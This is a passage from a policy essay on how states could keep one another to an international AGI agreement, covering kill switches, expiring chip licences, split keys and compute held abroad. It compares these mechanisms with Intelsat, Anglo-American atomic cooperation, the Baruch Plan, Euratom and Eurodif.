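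A state that makes its own chips could also leave the agreement gradually by producing new ones without the device. Petrie and colleagues use a simple model to estimate when states would stay. They find that an agreement could be stable if three conditions hold:

- A state that broke out would have at most a 75% chance of winning the race.
- It sees at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if countries develop AI without coordination.
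- It values dominance at less than about 1.5 times the present balance of power.

These limits leave little room for error. If the present balance is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are worth 0, breaking out at the limits has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01. A government slightly more confident of winning would have a clear reason to break out.

### Who can use a kill switch

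A kill switch lets members stop the machines even after the host has seized them. Sending a stop signal is unreliable because whoever holds the chips can block it. Petrie and colleagues argue that the only dependable remote switch is a licence that expires unless the other members renew it.

The host could still use the chips until the licences ran out, which might be almost a month if they were issued monthly. Davidson estimates that an intelligence explosion would take less than a day if Plan A collapsed in 2040. To guard against one that fast, the licences would have to last only hours, and a broken cable could then shut down the whole project.

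MacAskill would give the leaders of all nine founding countries access to kill switches, but leaves open whether one leader could act alone. Suppose that each founder has a 2% chance per year of using a switch wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. Suppose also that if the United States seized the system, each of the other eight would have a 30% chance of daring to respond. If they all decide independently, the chances are:

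| Founders needed to stop the machines | Chance of a wrongful shutdown each year | Chance of a shutdown after an American seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 94% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 74% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 45% |

Requiring two founders to agree to a shutdown looks like a reasonable compromise here, since it prevents most wrongful shutdowns and keeps most of the protection. But real governments would not decide independently. If the United States threatened all its allies at once, they might all hesitate.

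A switch that one member can use alone also invites blackmail. Going by their shares in MacAskill's plan, the United States would lose almost 28 times as much as the average smaller founder if the project were destroyed. A smaller founder could threaten to destroy it over a trade dispute. The threat might not be very believable from a small ally, which the United States could punish in other ways, but it would be more worrying from China.

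Members could limit the damage by requiring more of them to agree to more drastic actions. For example, two members might be able to pause the machines for a week, while destroying them would take five. Petrie and colleagues suggest that some uses, such as running a particular model the members had approved as safe, could stay permanently available without a licence. Hospitals using that model could then keep working during a dispute. But if the model turned out to be dangerous, members could not reliably correct these permissions.

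Patell and Guest consider a switch that needs no human decision. For example, it could cut power to important military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. This would remove the problem of frightened allies, but a false alarm could be disastrous, and a rival would have a reason to fake one. Locking the machines for a limited time would be safer than destroying them. The United States might also build new systems without the switch.

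### Data centres abroad as hostages

Members could also put the machines where other members can reach them, which requires no new technology. MacAskill would place half the project's compute in allied countries, so that the United States would lose that half if it seized the rest.

Losing the half of the chips held abroad may not slow an intelligence explosion enough to matter. If ten times as much compute makes one about five times faster, as the AI Futures Project assumes, losing half the compute would make it take only about 1.6 times as long. Making it take five times as long would require keeping nine tenths of the chips abroad, and the United States would be much less likely to agree to that.

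The compute escrow that Patell and Guest propose, in which the United States would use chips held in another country, works in a similar way. It could be temporary, with the chips returning to the United States a set number of years after the United States reached some level of AI. Its rivals would have that time to catch up or negotiate a new settlement. This would be useful if they expected to be much stronger by then, but otherwise it would only postpone the danger.

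If the United States put its chips abroad, the host country could also try to steal its model weights, because the United States would have to send them there to use the chips remotely. It would need secure enclaves to protect the weights from its host, just as its partners would in Virginia.

### What the locks leave out

Even perfect locks on the weights and chips would not stop a member from copying some of the model's abilities by distillation, which means training its own model on the joint model's answers. The project could limit how many questions each member asked and look for suspicious patterns. But members would want to keep some questions secret, especially military ones, and Ma and colleagues warn that hiding users' questions makes misuse harder to monitor. They suggest access controls, limits on use and checks on the answers instead.

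A kill switch also can't take back what the AI has already discovered. Patell and Guest point out that even an AI with no obviously threatening abilities could do research that later helped a state to dominate others. A member could print out a weapon design and keep it after the machines stopped. The chips also often can't distinguish good uses from bad ones. Petrie and colleagues note that if a model finds a security flaw, the chip can't detect whether the user plans to repair the flaw or exploit it.

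The staff would also remember how they built the system. In the discussion of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, one reply suggests sharing only some of the technical information, but adds that some spread of knowledge might be good because it would make power less concentrated. This seems right for a project meant to keep its members equal. But split keys and kill switches matter less as the staff learn more, because a member with enough chips could train a similar model at home.

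### Dual keys and coded locks

The best-known precedents for shared control of this kind are nuclear. From 1959 to 1963, Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles. British crews operated them, but a launch required both a British officer's key and an American officer's key, and the United States kept custody of the warheads. Italy and Turkey hosted American Jupiter missiles under similar arrangements.

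American custody was sometimes weak in practice. In 1960, visiting members of Congress found German aircraft on alert with American nuclear bombs, guarded by a single American sentry. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries. Patell and Guest cite such locks as evidence that a state can credibly restrict the use of a weapon. But they note that the locks stop individuals from firing without permission and do not bind the military as a whole.

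These arrangements gave the stronger state a veto over its allies' use of its weapons. Britain had a veto over the Thor missiles on its soil, but not over the missiles in the United States. The precedents therefore show that a strong state will share control of some of its weapons, which is much less than a joint AI project would require. Locks are also better suited to bombs than to model weights. A coded lock may only have to delay a thief until soldiers can recover the bomb, but nobody can recover weights once a thief has copied them.

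A recent court case suggests how the American government might react to a foreign kill switch. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over military use of its AI, Claude. The dispute began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the label 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A federal court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost.

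If the US government sees an American supplier's influence as a security risk, it would probably see a kill switch in Beijing, or even Berlin, as a much bigger one. The comparison isn't exact, because the government rejected Anthropic's limits, whereas it would accept a foreign switch only as part of a treaty that gave it something in return. But the Pentagon might well insist on keeping some powerful models outside any such treaty. The other members would then have to worry about a parallel American project that their switches couldn't stop.

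## What Intelsat shows about a dominant member

Governments formed Intelsat in 1964 to own a world network of communications satellites. The United States led the technology, held most of the votes and had the only Western rockets that could put the satellites into the right orbit. No kill switch or split key held it to the agreement, so Intelsat's history shows how well a dominant member keeps a bargain when it has only ordinary political and commercial reasons to do so.

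### Why the United States shared

In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first person in space. Two days later President Kennedy asked aides how the United States could win the space race, and one answer was a world satellite system. *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, by Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill (2025), gives three reasons why the US government wanted to build the system with other countries. It hoped for a quick victory in space, wanted to reach developing countries before communism did, and wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly that would mainly serve rich countries.

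AT&T planned to use satellites at medium altitude, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations to track them. The government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler stations. Geostationary satellites suited poorer countries and the American military.

The United States committed itself to a shared system before consulting its allies, who had not asked for one. But it needed their consent to put ground stations on their territory, and it needed an international body, in which each country had one vote, to reserve radio frequencies. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, then realised that they lacked the technology.

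The United States got most of what it wanted. Intelsat used geostationary satellites and reached world coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. It had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, started in 1971 and stayed small. American companies also did nearly all the work on Intelsat's first three generations of satellites.

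### How the American share fell

Under the interim treaty of 1964, each member's votes were proportional to its share of the costs, which depended on forecasts of telephone traffic. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created, cast the American votes and managed the system.

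Comsat could win an ordinary vote alone, as long as members with another 8.5% of the votes attended to make a quorum. For fourteen kinds of major decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, it needed members with another 12.5% to vote with it. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so Comsat also needed some European support. But if members were still deadlocked after 60 days over certain urgent matters, the requirement dropped to 8.5%, so a united Europe could delay the first satellites but couldn't stop them if those three countries sided with Comsat.

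New members could take up to 17% of the votes, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion. The United States, which started with 61%, would therefore keep at least 50.6% (0.83 × 61). The combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan would fall to about 7.1%, so the United States would then need one more supporter, though it could find one among the new members.

The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the treaty promised a permanent agreement later, in which every member would help to set general policy. All sides expected the American lead to shrink by then. The promise was difficult to enforce, because the interim treaty would last until a new one replaced it. The new treaty needed the approval of members with two thirds of the shares, so the United States could have blocked it. According to Hadshar and MacAskill, American negotiators had wanted to keep the interim treaty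 going for as long as they could. The members had aimed to finish the new treaty by January 1970, but it took effect only in February 1973.

The United States approved the Intelsat agreement despite giving up a lot. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) based votes on each member's use of the satellites and capped each member's share at 40%. The board would divide any excess equally among the other members.

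| | Interim treaty, from 1964 | Permanent treaty, from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61%, falling to no less than 50.6% | Based on use, up to 40% |
| Votes needed for a major decision | The United States plus 12.5%, or sometimes 8.5% | Four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors |
| Could the United States block it alone? | Yes | Not if all but three governors agreed |
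| Manager | Comsat | Comsat until 1979, then Intelsat's own staff |

With 40% of the votes, the United States could still stop the other governors from reaching a two-thirds majority. But on a board of about 20, any 17 governors could pass a decision whatever their share of the votes, so the United States needed three allies to be sure of blocking one. Members could also amend the treaty without American consent if 85% of them approved.

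The American share kept falling as other countries used the satellites more. It was 24% around 1984, according to Goodale's *The New Cable-TV Act*, and 19% in 1996, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. The United States was still the largest member, but with 24% it could not block even a two-thirds vote on its own.

Hadshar and MacAskill explain the concession as a trade. The United States cared most about early decisions, especially the choice of satellite, and was willing to give up later influence in exchange for control over them. By 1973 it had the system it wanted. Any member could also leave on three months' notice, so the network might have lost some users if the United States had refused to concede.

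### Symphonie and the American rockets

The United States also had power that did not depend on votes, because Europe could not yet launch a communications satellite. In 1965 the White House adopted a policy of not helping other countries build satellite systems outside Intelsat's rules.

France and West Germany nevertheless agreed in June 1967 to build two satellites of their own, called Symphonie. They described the project as experimental, but French officials said privately that it was the first stage of a working system, according to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970). The agency thought the two governments wanted to catch up in aerospace technology and to avoid a minor role in Intelsat.

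Symphonie brought benefits before its first satellite was launched. The CIA reported that the non-American share of Intelsat's satellite contracts rose from nothing in the first generation to between 28% and 37% in the fourth, and saw some evidence that the project had helped. Under pressure from France and others, Intelsat's members also agreed to allow regional systems that were technically compatible with the global one and did it no "significant economic harm". A declassified American memorandum in the National Archives, written before talks on the permanent treaty began in 1969, had described regional systems as a danger to Intelsat's whole structure.

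The permanent treaty required a member planning a separate international system to share information about it and consult Intelsat's Assembly, in which every country had one vote. The Assembly then had six months to give its findings, which were only recommendations, so the member could go ahead even if the Assembly objected.

The United States could turn this advice into something closer to a veto by making launches on American rockets depend on it. In October 1970 the State Department official U. Alexis Johnson made European governments a preliminary offer to launch their satellites unless Intelsat found against them. Comsat objected, and in January 1971 Johnson wrote to its president that Europe would instead have to win two thirds of the Assembly. If all 77 members voted, Europe would now need 52 votes in favour, whereas under the October offer 26 would have been enough to prevent a two-thirds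 vote against it. In the *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, he saw "only the remotest possibility" that a proposal would pass if the United States opposed it as harmful to Intelsat.

In 1968 NASA offered to launch Symphonie for a fee if everyone agreed that it was experimental. Symphonie's sponsors took this to mean that the United States would not launch a commercial version, and chose Europa II, a European rocket still in development. Europa II failed in November 1971, and its backers cancelled it in 1973. France and West Germany then went back to NASA, confirmed that Symphonie was experimental and promised to follow Intelsat's decisions if they ever put it into regular service. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* describes the terms more strongly, as a ban on commercial use. NASA launched the satellites in 1974 and 1975.

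In July 1973 European governments approved a new rocket, Ariane, partly because of the American launch conditions. France had long wanted independence from the United States in rockets, while Britain would have preferred to buy American ones. In early 1984, Ariane put an Intelsat satellite into orbit (NZPA-AP's *Shuttle 'unfair' to Europeans*). Two years later, with commercial flights on the American space shuttle in doubt, Intelsat moved more of its satellites to Ariane (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

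The United States used its rockets to get its way for a few years, but this helped create a competitor. Using AI chips to overrule its partners in a joint project might have a similar result, because they would have a stronger reason to develop their own chips.

### How the United States left the monopoly

By the early 1980s, some American companies wanted to compete with Intelsat. Orion Satellite Corporation applied for a licence in March 1983, and four more companies had followed by May 1984, according to a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decision in JAXA's space-law collection. The Reagan administration kept the applications on hold while it decided what to do. On 28 November 1984, Reagan declared in *Presidential Determination No. 85-2* that separate international satellite systems were "required in the national interest".

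This reversed two decades of American support for a single system, but it did not break the treaty. The United States promised to consult Intelsat, as the treaty required. It also limited the new systems to customised services that did not connect to the public telephone network, which protected Intelsat's main business.

The other members could not vote down this decision, because the Assembly could still only make recommendations. Their real power was over access to private satellites, which were of little use unless foreign governments let people connect to them. Many of Intelsat's owners were national telephone monopolies with influence over who could connect. GAO (2005) found that this ownership, along with Intelsat's status as an organisation of governments, made it hard for the new companies to compete.

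The companies began to call for Intelsat's privatisation, and Congress supported them with the ORBIT Act of 2000. The United States did not have enough votes to privatise Intelsat alone, but it could restrict access to the American market. From April 2001, the US Code's *Communications Competition and Privatization* required the FCC to apply a competition test before licensing Intelsat to provide many services in the United States. In July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites and financial assets to a private company.

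Intelsat's privatization had other causes besides American pressure. Its own decision-makers thought that a private company could act faster, and most rich countries had stopped supporting the old arrangement. Intelsat charged everyone the same rate for the same service, so when competitors forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor countries too, where it could otherwise have charged much more. The end of the Cold War had also weakened America's original reason for providing the service.

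The United States kept its promise to share more control as other countries grew, but it stopped defending the monopoly once its interests changed. Reagan's decision was easy to reconcile with the treaty because it required so little of a member that wanted to compete. A joint AI project would have to forbid such competition, and its leading member would face much more pressure to break the rule.

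### Hadshar and MacAskill's reading

Hadshar and MacAskill focus on Intelsat's early years and are more hopeful. They see Intelsat as proof that several governments can build a commercially and strategically important technology together, and that both the leader and its allies can gain. Weighted voting let the United States keep control while giving its allies some influence, although most decisions were unanimous in practice. The founders signed the interim treaty only two years after Congress passed the law that created Comsat. They moved this quickly partly because they began with a small group and left the hardest questions for later.

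They think a joint project could also steer AI development, much as Intelsat adopted geostationary satellites over AT&T's design. It could fund safe applications and prohibit dangerous ones.

Hadshar and MacAskill do not argue that an international AGI project is desirable, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project. They accept that AGI would matter much more militarily than communications satellites did, and suggest giving full technical access only to a small group of close allies. They point out that the United States depends on its allies more for AI, especially for chips, than it did for satellites. This gives the allies more bargaining power but could make negotiations slower.

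Two of their caveats are especially important for commitment. They leave open whether anyone could enforce the rules on a member that had gained a decisive advantage. They also say that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if it expects its lead to grow. In the 1960s everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so by promising to accept a smaller share, the United States mostly gave up what it was likely to lose anyway. (MacAskill's own plan for AGI would give the United States 52%, close to the minimum it had under the interim treaty.) But if AI helps to build better AI, the leader may expect to need its partners less every year.

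### Where AI differs

A satellite network becomes more useful as more countries join. Intelsat could link 171 pairs of countries with its 19 founding members, and 5,886 pairs with its 109 members in 1983. If the United States had seized the satellites and driven the others away, Americans would have had far fewer people to call. An AI model can work just as well without partners, and its owner may gain more from it if rivals have nothing similar.

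Members could also see if anyone ran a competing telephone service, because satellite companies had to apply for licences, use radio frequencies and connect to ground stations. But a state might be able to hide a parallel AI project in data centres that also do ordinary work. Intelsat's rules did not cover systems built solely for national security. Armed forces had their own satellites, so Intelsat does not show whether the United States would have shared control of those that mattered most in war.

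The largest difference is what members stood to lose. Control of Intelsat affected contracts, prices and prestige, but no country risked conquest by losing a vote there. In the worked example's terms, Intelsat hardly changed anyone's chance of winning a war, so its members did not need to solve the commitment problem. When European governments disliked the American launch conditions, they could spend years building their own rocket. A state that expected its rival to have superintelligence soon might not think it had that much time.

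## Atomic partnerships and who kept control

Atomic energy is a closer parallel to frontier AI than satellites are, because the partners shared a technology that could decide a war. Britain and the United States built the first bombs together. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. Six European countries gave Euratom, their atomic energy community, legal ownership of plutonium and enriched uranium, and Iran bought a share of an enrichment plant in France. The partners had vetoes, votes or ownership on paper, but the country that had the plants and knew how to run them usually kept control.

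An atomic bomb needs either plutonium or uranium with a high share of one form, uranium-235. Natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235. Enrichment plants raise that share, and reactors turn some of their uranium into plutonium. Both kinds of facility are expensive and take years to build.

### The Quebec Agreement

British scientists led early research on the bomb, and in October 1941 President Roosevelt offered Churchill a joint project. Churchill took two months to reply, and the two programmes stayed separate. By July 1942 the Americans had overtaken the British. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and urged him to trade it for a merger while he still could. Within months the Americans had stopped sharing most of what they knew. Like the mining companies, Britain lost bargaining power over time, but it did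 so before signing a contract.

Churchill regained some control for Britain in August 1943. In the *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943), Britain and the United States promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. This gave Britain a stronger veto than the allies have in MacAskill's plan, where four founders are needed to block a deployment.

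The rest of the agreement favoured the United States. To avoid building the large plants twice during the war, the partners left them mostly to the Americans. They would exchange scientific research in full, but would share information about designing and running the plants only under special arrangements. The American president would decide how Britain could use atomic energy commercially after the war. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about what the agreement meant. The committee answered to the governments, so it could not overrule one that broke the agreement.

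The United States did respect the veto once. In July 1945 the British representative told the committee that his government agreed to using the bomb against Japan. This was an easy case because Britain did not want to refuse.

### After the bomb worked

Roosevelt and Churchill had also agreed in September 1944 that full collaboration would continue after the war until both sides chose to end it. Roosevelt died seven months later, and American officials at first could not find their copy of the agreement because someone had filed it among naval papers.

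President Truman and the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, tried again in November 1945. With Canada's prime minister, they signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation". Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* describes how this failed. Attlee thought the phrase covered help with building a plutonium reactor in Britain, but Truman replied that it covered only basic science. American officials also worried about helping to build such reactors in a country so exposed to attack, and said they would have to register any new agreement with the United Nations.

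Congress then ended most of the cooperation by passing the McMahon Act in August 1946. The law barred exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that international safeguards worked (Atomic Archive, *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, 1946). Anyone who passed on secret atomic data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. All fissionable material under American jurisdiction became the property of an American commission, whatever Britain had contributed to it. A foreign agreement could override the law only if the Senate approved it as a treaty or Congress later approved it.

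Roosevelt had kept the Quebec Agreement secret, and Congress passed the McMahon Act without seeing the agreement. Senator Brien McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no McMahon Act if the senators had known about it. He may have said this out of politeness to an aggrieved ally, but the secrecy clearly hurt Britain, because legislators could hardly defend a promise they had never heard of.

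### How Britain lost its veto

Britain still had some uranium. From July 1946 it split new ore equally with the United States, and it built up a stock of about 3,200 tons while the American programme ran short. Britain therefore controlled something the United States would need repeatedly, which the evidence from business suggests is the best protection a weaker partner can have.

The American senators who now knew about the veto wanted to end it. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records that Senator Arthur Vandenberg said in November 1947 that he would propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if the American government failed to get what it wanted. Britain was nearly bankrupt and needed that aid.

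Lovett (1948) described the talks to Congress in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*. The British negotiators arrived with apparent orders not to ship "a single pound" of their stockpile. The Americans argued that no part of the Western world could feel secure if the American bomb programme slowed down. The British negotiators went home to consult and returned ready to agree. Under the arrangement of 7 January 1948, the United States got all the ore from the Belgian Congo for two years and most of Britain's idle stock. Britain lost its veto over the bomb and got an exchange of information in nine areas, on terms Lovett described as "heavily loaded in our favor".

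Britain could not enforce the Quebec Agreement because the bombs and the plants were in the United States, and no court could order Congress to respect a secret promise. Withholding uranium would have weakened the country Britain relied on for its defence. Plan A's threat to destroy data centres has a similar weakness.

In December 1950, Attlee regained part of the veto for about a day. He flew to Washington after a press conference gave the impression that Truman might use the bomb against China, and Truman told him that he would not consider using it without consulting Britain. *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (Jessup, 1950) records that Attlee asked for this in writing. Truman refused, saying that if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not make it better. American officials then drafted a weaker statement for the public communiqué and asked the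 British to delete the promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged with the Americans but kept it in their own files.

By then Britain was building its own bomb. Attlee and five other ministers had made the decision on 8 January 1947. The UK Government's *What's the Context?* (2022) points out that the ministers in charge of spending were absent, and that the country could not afford the programme. A British Academy chronology shows that two of these ministers had already objected to spending £30–40 million on an enrichment plant. But Britain had scientists who had worked on the American project and could now come home, and it tested a bomb in October 1952.

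The United States resumed full cooperation only in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb. A treaty that year let the two countries exchange nuclear materials, technology and information. Britain's own weapons were one reason for the change, but the Soviet Union also had hydrogen bombs by then, and the United States had less to protect by keeping secrets from an ally. Still, what British scientists had learned helped Britain more than its veto did. Turning that knowledge into a bomb took nearly six years, and Britain could wait that long because the United States was a friend.

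### Plants that no country would gain by seizing

While the partnership with Britain was failing, the American government was considering a much bigger plan. In March 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Oppenheimer, Thomas and colleagues, 1946) proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. People usually call the document the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after the two officials who led the work. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb, supplied many of its ideas.

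The report rejected a system in which countries ran their own plants and inspectors watched for cheating. The inspectors would have to understand the plants as well as the staff did, and look for small diversions of material that governments had strong reasons to hide. Under the report's plan, the Authority would control the world's uranium, run all the enrichment plants and large plutonium reactors, and do its own research. Countries could still do safer work under licence, such as using radioactive materials in medicine. A national enrichment plant would then be a violation in itself, whatever purpose the country gave for it.

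The report also considered what would happen if a government seized the plants and stockpiles on its territory. The Authority would spread these among many countries, so the other powers would have similar plants within reach, and everyone would know of a seizure at once. Suppose there were ten equal plants, two in each of five countries. A country that seized its two would have a fifth of the world's capacity and would still have to make the bombs. The others could respond by taking over the remaining eight plants.

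In the worked example, the declining state could accept a much greater risk of seizure if the thief stood to gain less. Spreading out the plants would reduce that gain without any lock or veto.

But the Soviet Union had no plants yet, so somebody would first have to build them there. Even with equal plants, the two countries would not be equal while only the Americans had made a bomb. The balance would come at the end of the plan, so the order of the earlier steps mattered a great deal.

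### Who should go first

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen as his representative, presented a revised version of the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the original report as relying more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Baruch added penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working.

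Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, though only the United States had any. They would work out the controls separately.

| | What happens first | What each side has if the plan then collapses |
|---|---|---|
| American proposal | The Soviet Union opens its territory and puts its atomic industry under the Authority | The United States still has bombs. The Soviet Union has none and has shown outsiders where its industry is. |
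| Soviet proposal | The United States destroys its bombs | The United States has plants and experience but no bombs. The Soviet Union may have a secret programme. |

Each government wanted the other to take the risk of going first. The Soviet Union also objected to losing its veto, because most members of the United Nations then sided with the United States. Without the veto, that majority might have decided how much atomic power the Soviet economy could have and punished Moscow for disobeying.

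The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, according to a 2025 RAND study of nuclear history by Boudreaux and colleagues, as reported in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Boudreaux and colleagues warn that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. This is a serious problem for MacAskill's allied project, which would require China to stop its own frontier training before it could be sure of anything in return.

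Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the years from 1944 to 1951 and drew the more hopeful lesson that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. They argue that the shock of the bomb made leaders take seriously ideas that would normally have seemed naive. In Hatz's summary, they blame the schemes' failure on growing Cold War tension, fears about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics. This leaves open whether better diplomacy could have succeeded.

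It seems unlikely. Stalin already had a bomb programme, helped by spies such as Klaus Fuchs, and would have had to give it up while the United States was still armed. The American plan's broad support also came mostly from countries with little to surrender. A chronology by US officials, ICAAD's *Disarmament Negotiations*, shows that the UN General Assembly backed the plan by 40 votes to 6 in November 1948, but the Soviet Union was one of the six. In September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

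Boudreaux and colleagues contrast this failure with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the superpowers supported once each could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. The treaty required much less of them, since they kept their own weapons. But the contrast fits Goldstein and Salib's view that rivals should make a deal while they are nearly equal in power, because in 1946 the United States had a monopoly on the bomb and the Soviet Union expected to break it.

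### What Euratom owned

In 1957 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty creating the European Atomic Energy Community, Euratom. The treaty seemed to do in Europe what Baruch had failed to do for the world. Euratom would own the "special fissile materials" (plutonium and enriched uranium) in its members' territory. Its Supply Agency would have the first right to buy any that members produced, and the exclusive right to make supply contracts.

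The Community's ownership was much more limited than it sounded. Under the treaty, a company or government that had lawfully acquired the material could use and consume it without limit, as long as it followed the safety and inspection rules. The holder also took any gain or loss from price changes. The Community held legal title and kept the accounts, but the plutonium stayed in French or German buildings under French or German guard.

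Euratom owned only the nuclear material that its inspectors could check, and the treaty exempted from inspection any material that a country was processing for defence or keeping at a military site. A government could therefore remove plutonium from common ownership by assigning it to a bomb.

France insisted on this freedom. Some of Euratom's early supporters had wanted it to be wholly peaceful, but in July 1956 the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, assured parliament that Euratom would not stop France from making nuclear weapons. France made its own plutonium at Marcoule and tested a bomb in February 1960, two years after the treaty took effect. France had also wanted a joint European enrichment plant, but its partners preferred to buy cheap enriched uranium from the United States, so France built its own plant for its weapons programme.

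France's partners had accepted the exemption, so none of this broke the treaty. But France did break the rules by making supply contracts without the Agency. It argued that this part of the treaty had lapsed, and the European Court of Justice ruled against it in 1971. Even after the ruling, the Agency mostly signed contracts that users had negotiated themselves.

Euratom was better at keeping track of nuclear material. Plants have to report what they hold, and inspectors check the records against the material itself. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of enriched uranium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg, it should have 105 kg left. If the inspectors find 103 kg, someone has to explain the missing 2 kg. Penalties range from a warning to taking the material away. In 1990 the European Commission put a German fuel company under outside administration for four months for breaking the rules.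 The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants around the world, has worked with Euratom's inspectors since the 1970s and uses their accounts.

This helped countries like West Germany to show that their nuclear programmes were civil, but it did not prevent every loss. In November 1968 a ship left Antwerp for Genoa with about 200 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate, in a transfer that Euratom had approved. The cargo never arrived and probably went to Israel. Euratom eventually found from its records that the uranium was missing, but by then nobody could get it back.

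### Iran's share of a French plant

France founded the company Eurodif with other European countries in 1973 to enrich uranium for power stations. Sweden soon left, and the Shah's Iran took its place in 1975. Iran bought 40% of a Franco-Iranian company that owned 25% of Eurodif, which gave it an indirect 10% stake. It also lent the French atomic energy commission $1 billion to help build the enrichment plant, and expected a tenth of the output.

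The plant was at Tricastin, in southern France, and used French technology that the other shareholders could not examine. It started production in 1979, just as the Shah fell. Iran's new government cancelled its nuclear orders and stopped paying, but later asked for its uranium. France refused. The two governments settled their financial dispute in 1991, when France agreed to repay the loan with interest, a total of about $1.6 billion. Iran kept its shares but received no enriched uranium.

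Iran was partly responsible, because it had abandoned its contracts. But once it changed its mind, its shares gave it no way to make France deliver. Iranian officials have often cited Eurodif as the reason their country had to enrich uranium at home, which it learned to do with designs from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The argument is convenient for a government that hid its enrichment programme for years, but Eurodif is still a fair example of how little ownership without custody helps in a political dispute. A foreign shareholder in Bostrom's AGI company would be in a similar position if the host government blocked exports of the model.

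### Who could go alone

| | Who held the material | Who held the knowledge | Who could go alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec Agreement | The United States, except for Britain's uranium ore | Both partners knew the science, but the Americans knew far more about the plants | The United States at once, and Britain by 1952 |
| Baruch Plan | The Authority would have held it, in plants in many countries | The Americans, and soon the Soviet Union through research and spying | The United States at once, and the Soviet Union by 1949 |
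| Euratom | Companies and governments in each member state | Each country's own scientists, with France ahead on weapons | France |
| Eurodif | France | France | France |

Britain and Iran both lost what they had been promised under their agreements. Britain could respond by building a bomb, but Iran took decades to build an enrichment industry. France had kept the right to make weapons outside Euratom from the beginning, so it never had to find out whether its partners would let it leave.

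None of these cases shows how a real international owner would have behaved. The Authority, which would have had its own staff in its own plants, was never created. Governments either refused to create such an owner or stripped it of its powers first, which is a different failure from a member seizing one that already existed.

### How weights differ from uranium

Euratom's method of counting material would not detect the theft of model weights. Stealing 2 kg of uranium leaves 2 kg less in the stock, but copying a model leaves the original file unchanged. A joint project would therefore need to control every machine that could read the file.

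AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that companies can copy knowledge and models indefinitely, while nuclear technology depends on scarce raw materials found in only some places. Chips are the better equivalent of uranium because inspectors can count them. But Hatz notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that nothing in nuclear history corresponds to the release of a trained model's weights. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with several older technologies and finds that different kinds of AI suit different models of governance, including the nuclear one.

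Stolen weights are also useful sooner than a seized reactor. A government that seized a data centre with readable weights could be running the model the same day. Producing weapons from a plutonium reactor seized in 1950 would have taken months or years, which would have given the other powers time to respond.

Model weights are easier to share than atomic plants. Building matching plants around the world would have taken years and enormous sums, but a joint project could get much the same protection by giving every member a copy of the weights, provided each had the chips to run them. The project would still have to distribute each new version, because a member that took the next model before the others received it would gain a lead.

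Members can also encrypt the weights and split the key among themselves. The 1946 planners proposed a similar safeguard, which was to "denature" atomic fuel by mixing in other forms of uranium or plutonium to make it unsuitable for bombs. This works fairly well for uranium, which a thief would have to enrich again, but poorly for plutonium. Encryption with a good split key would be much stronger protection than denaturing either fuel, but only until the members decrypted the model to use it.

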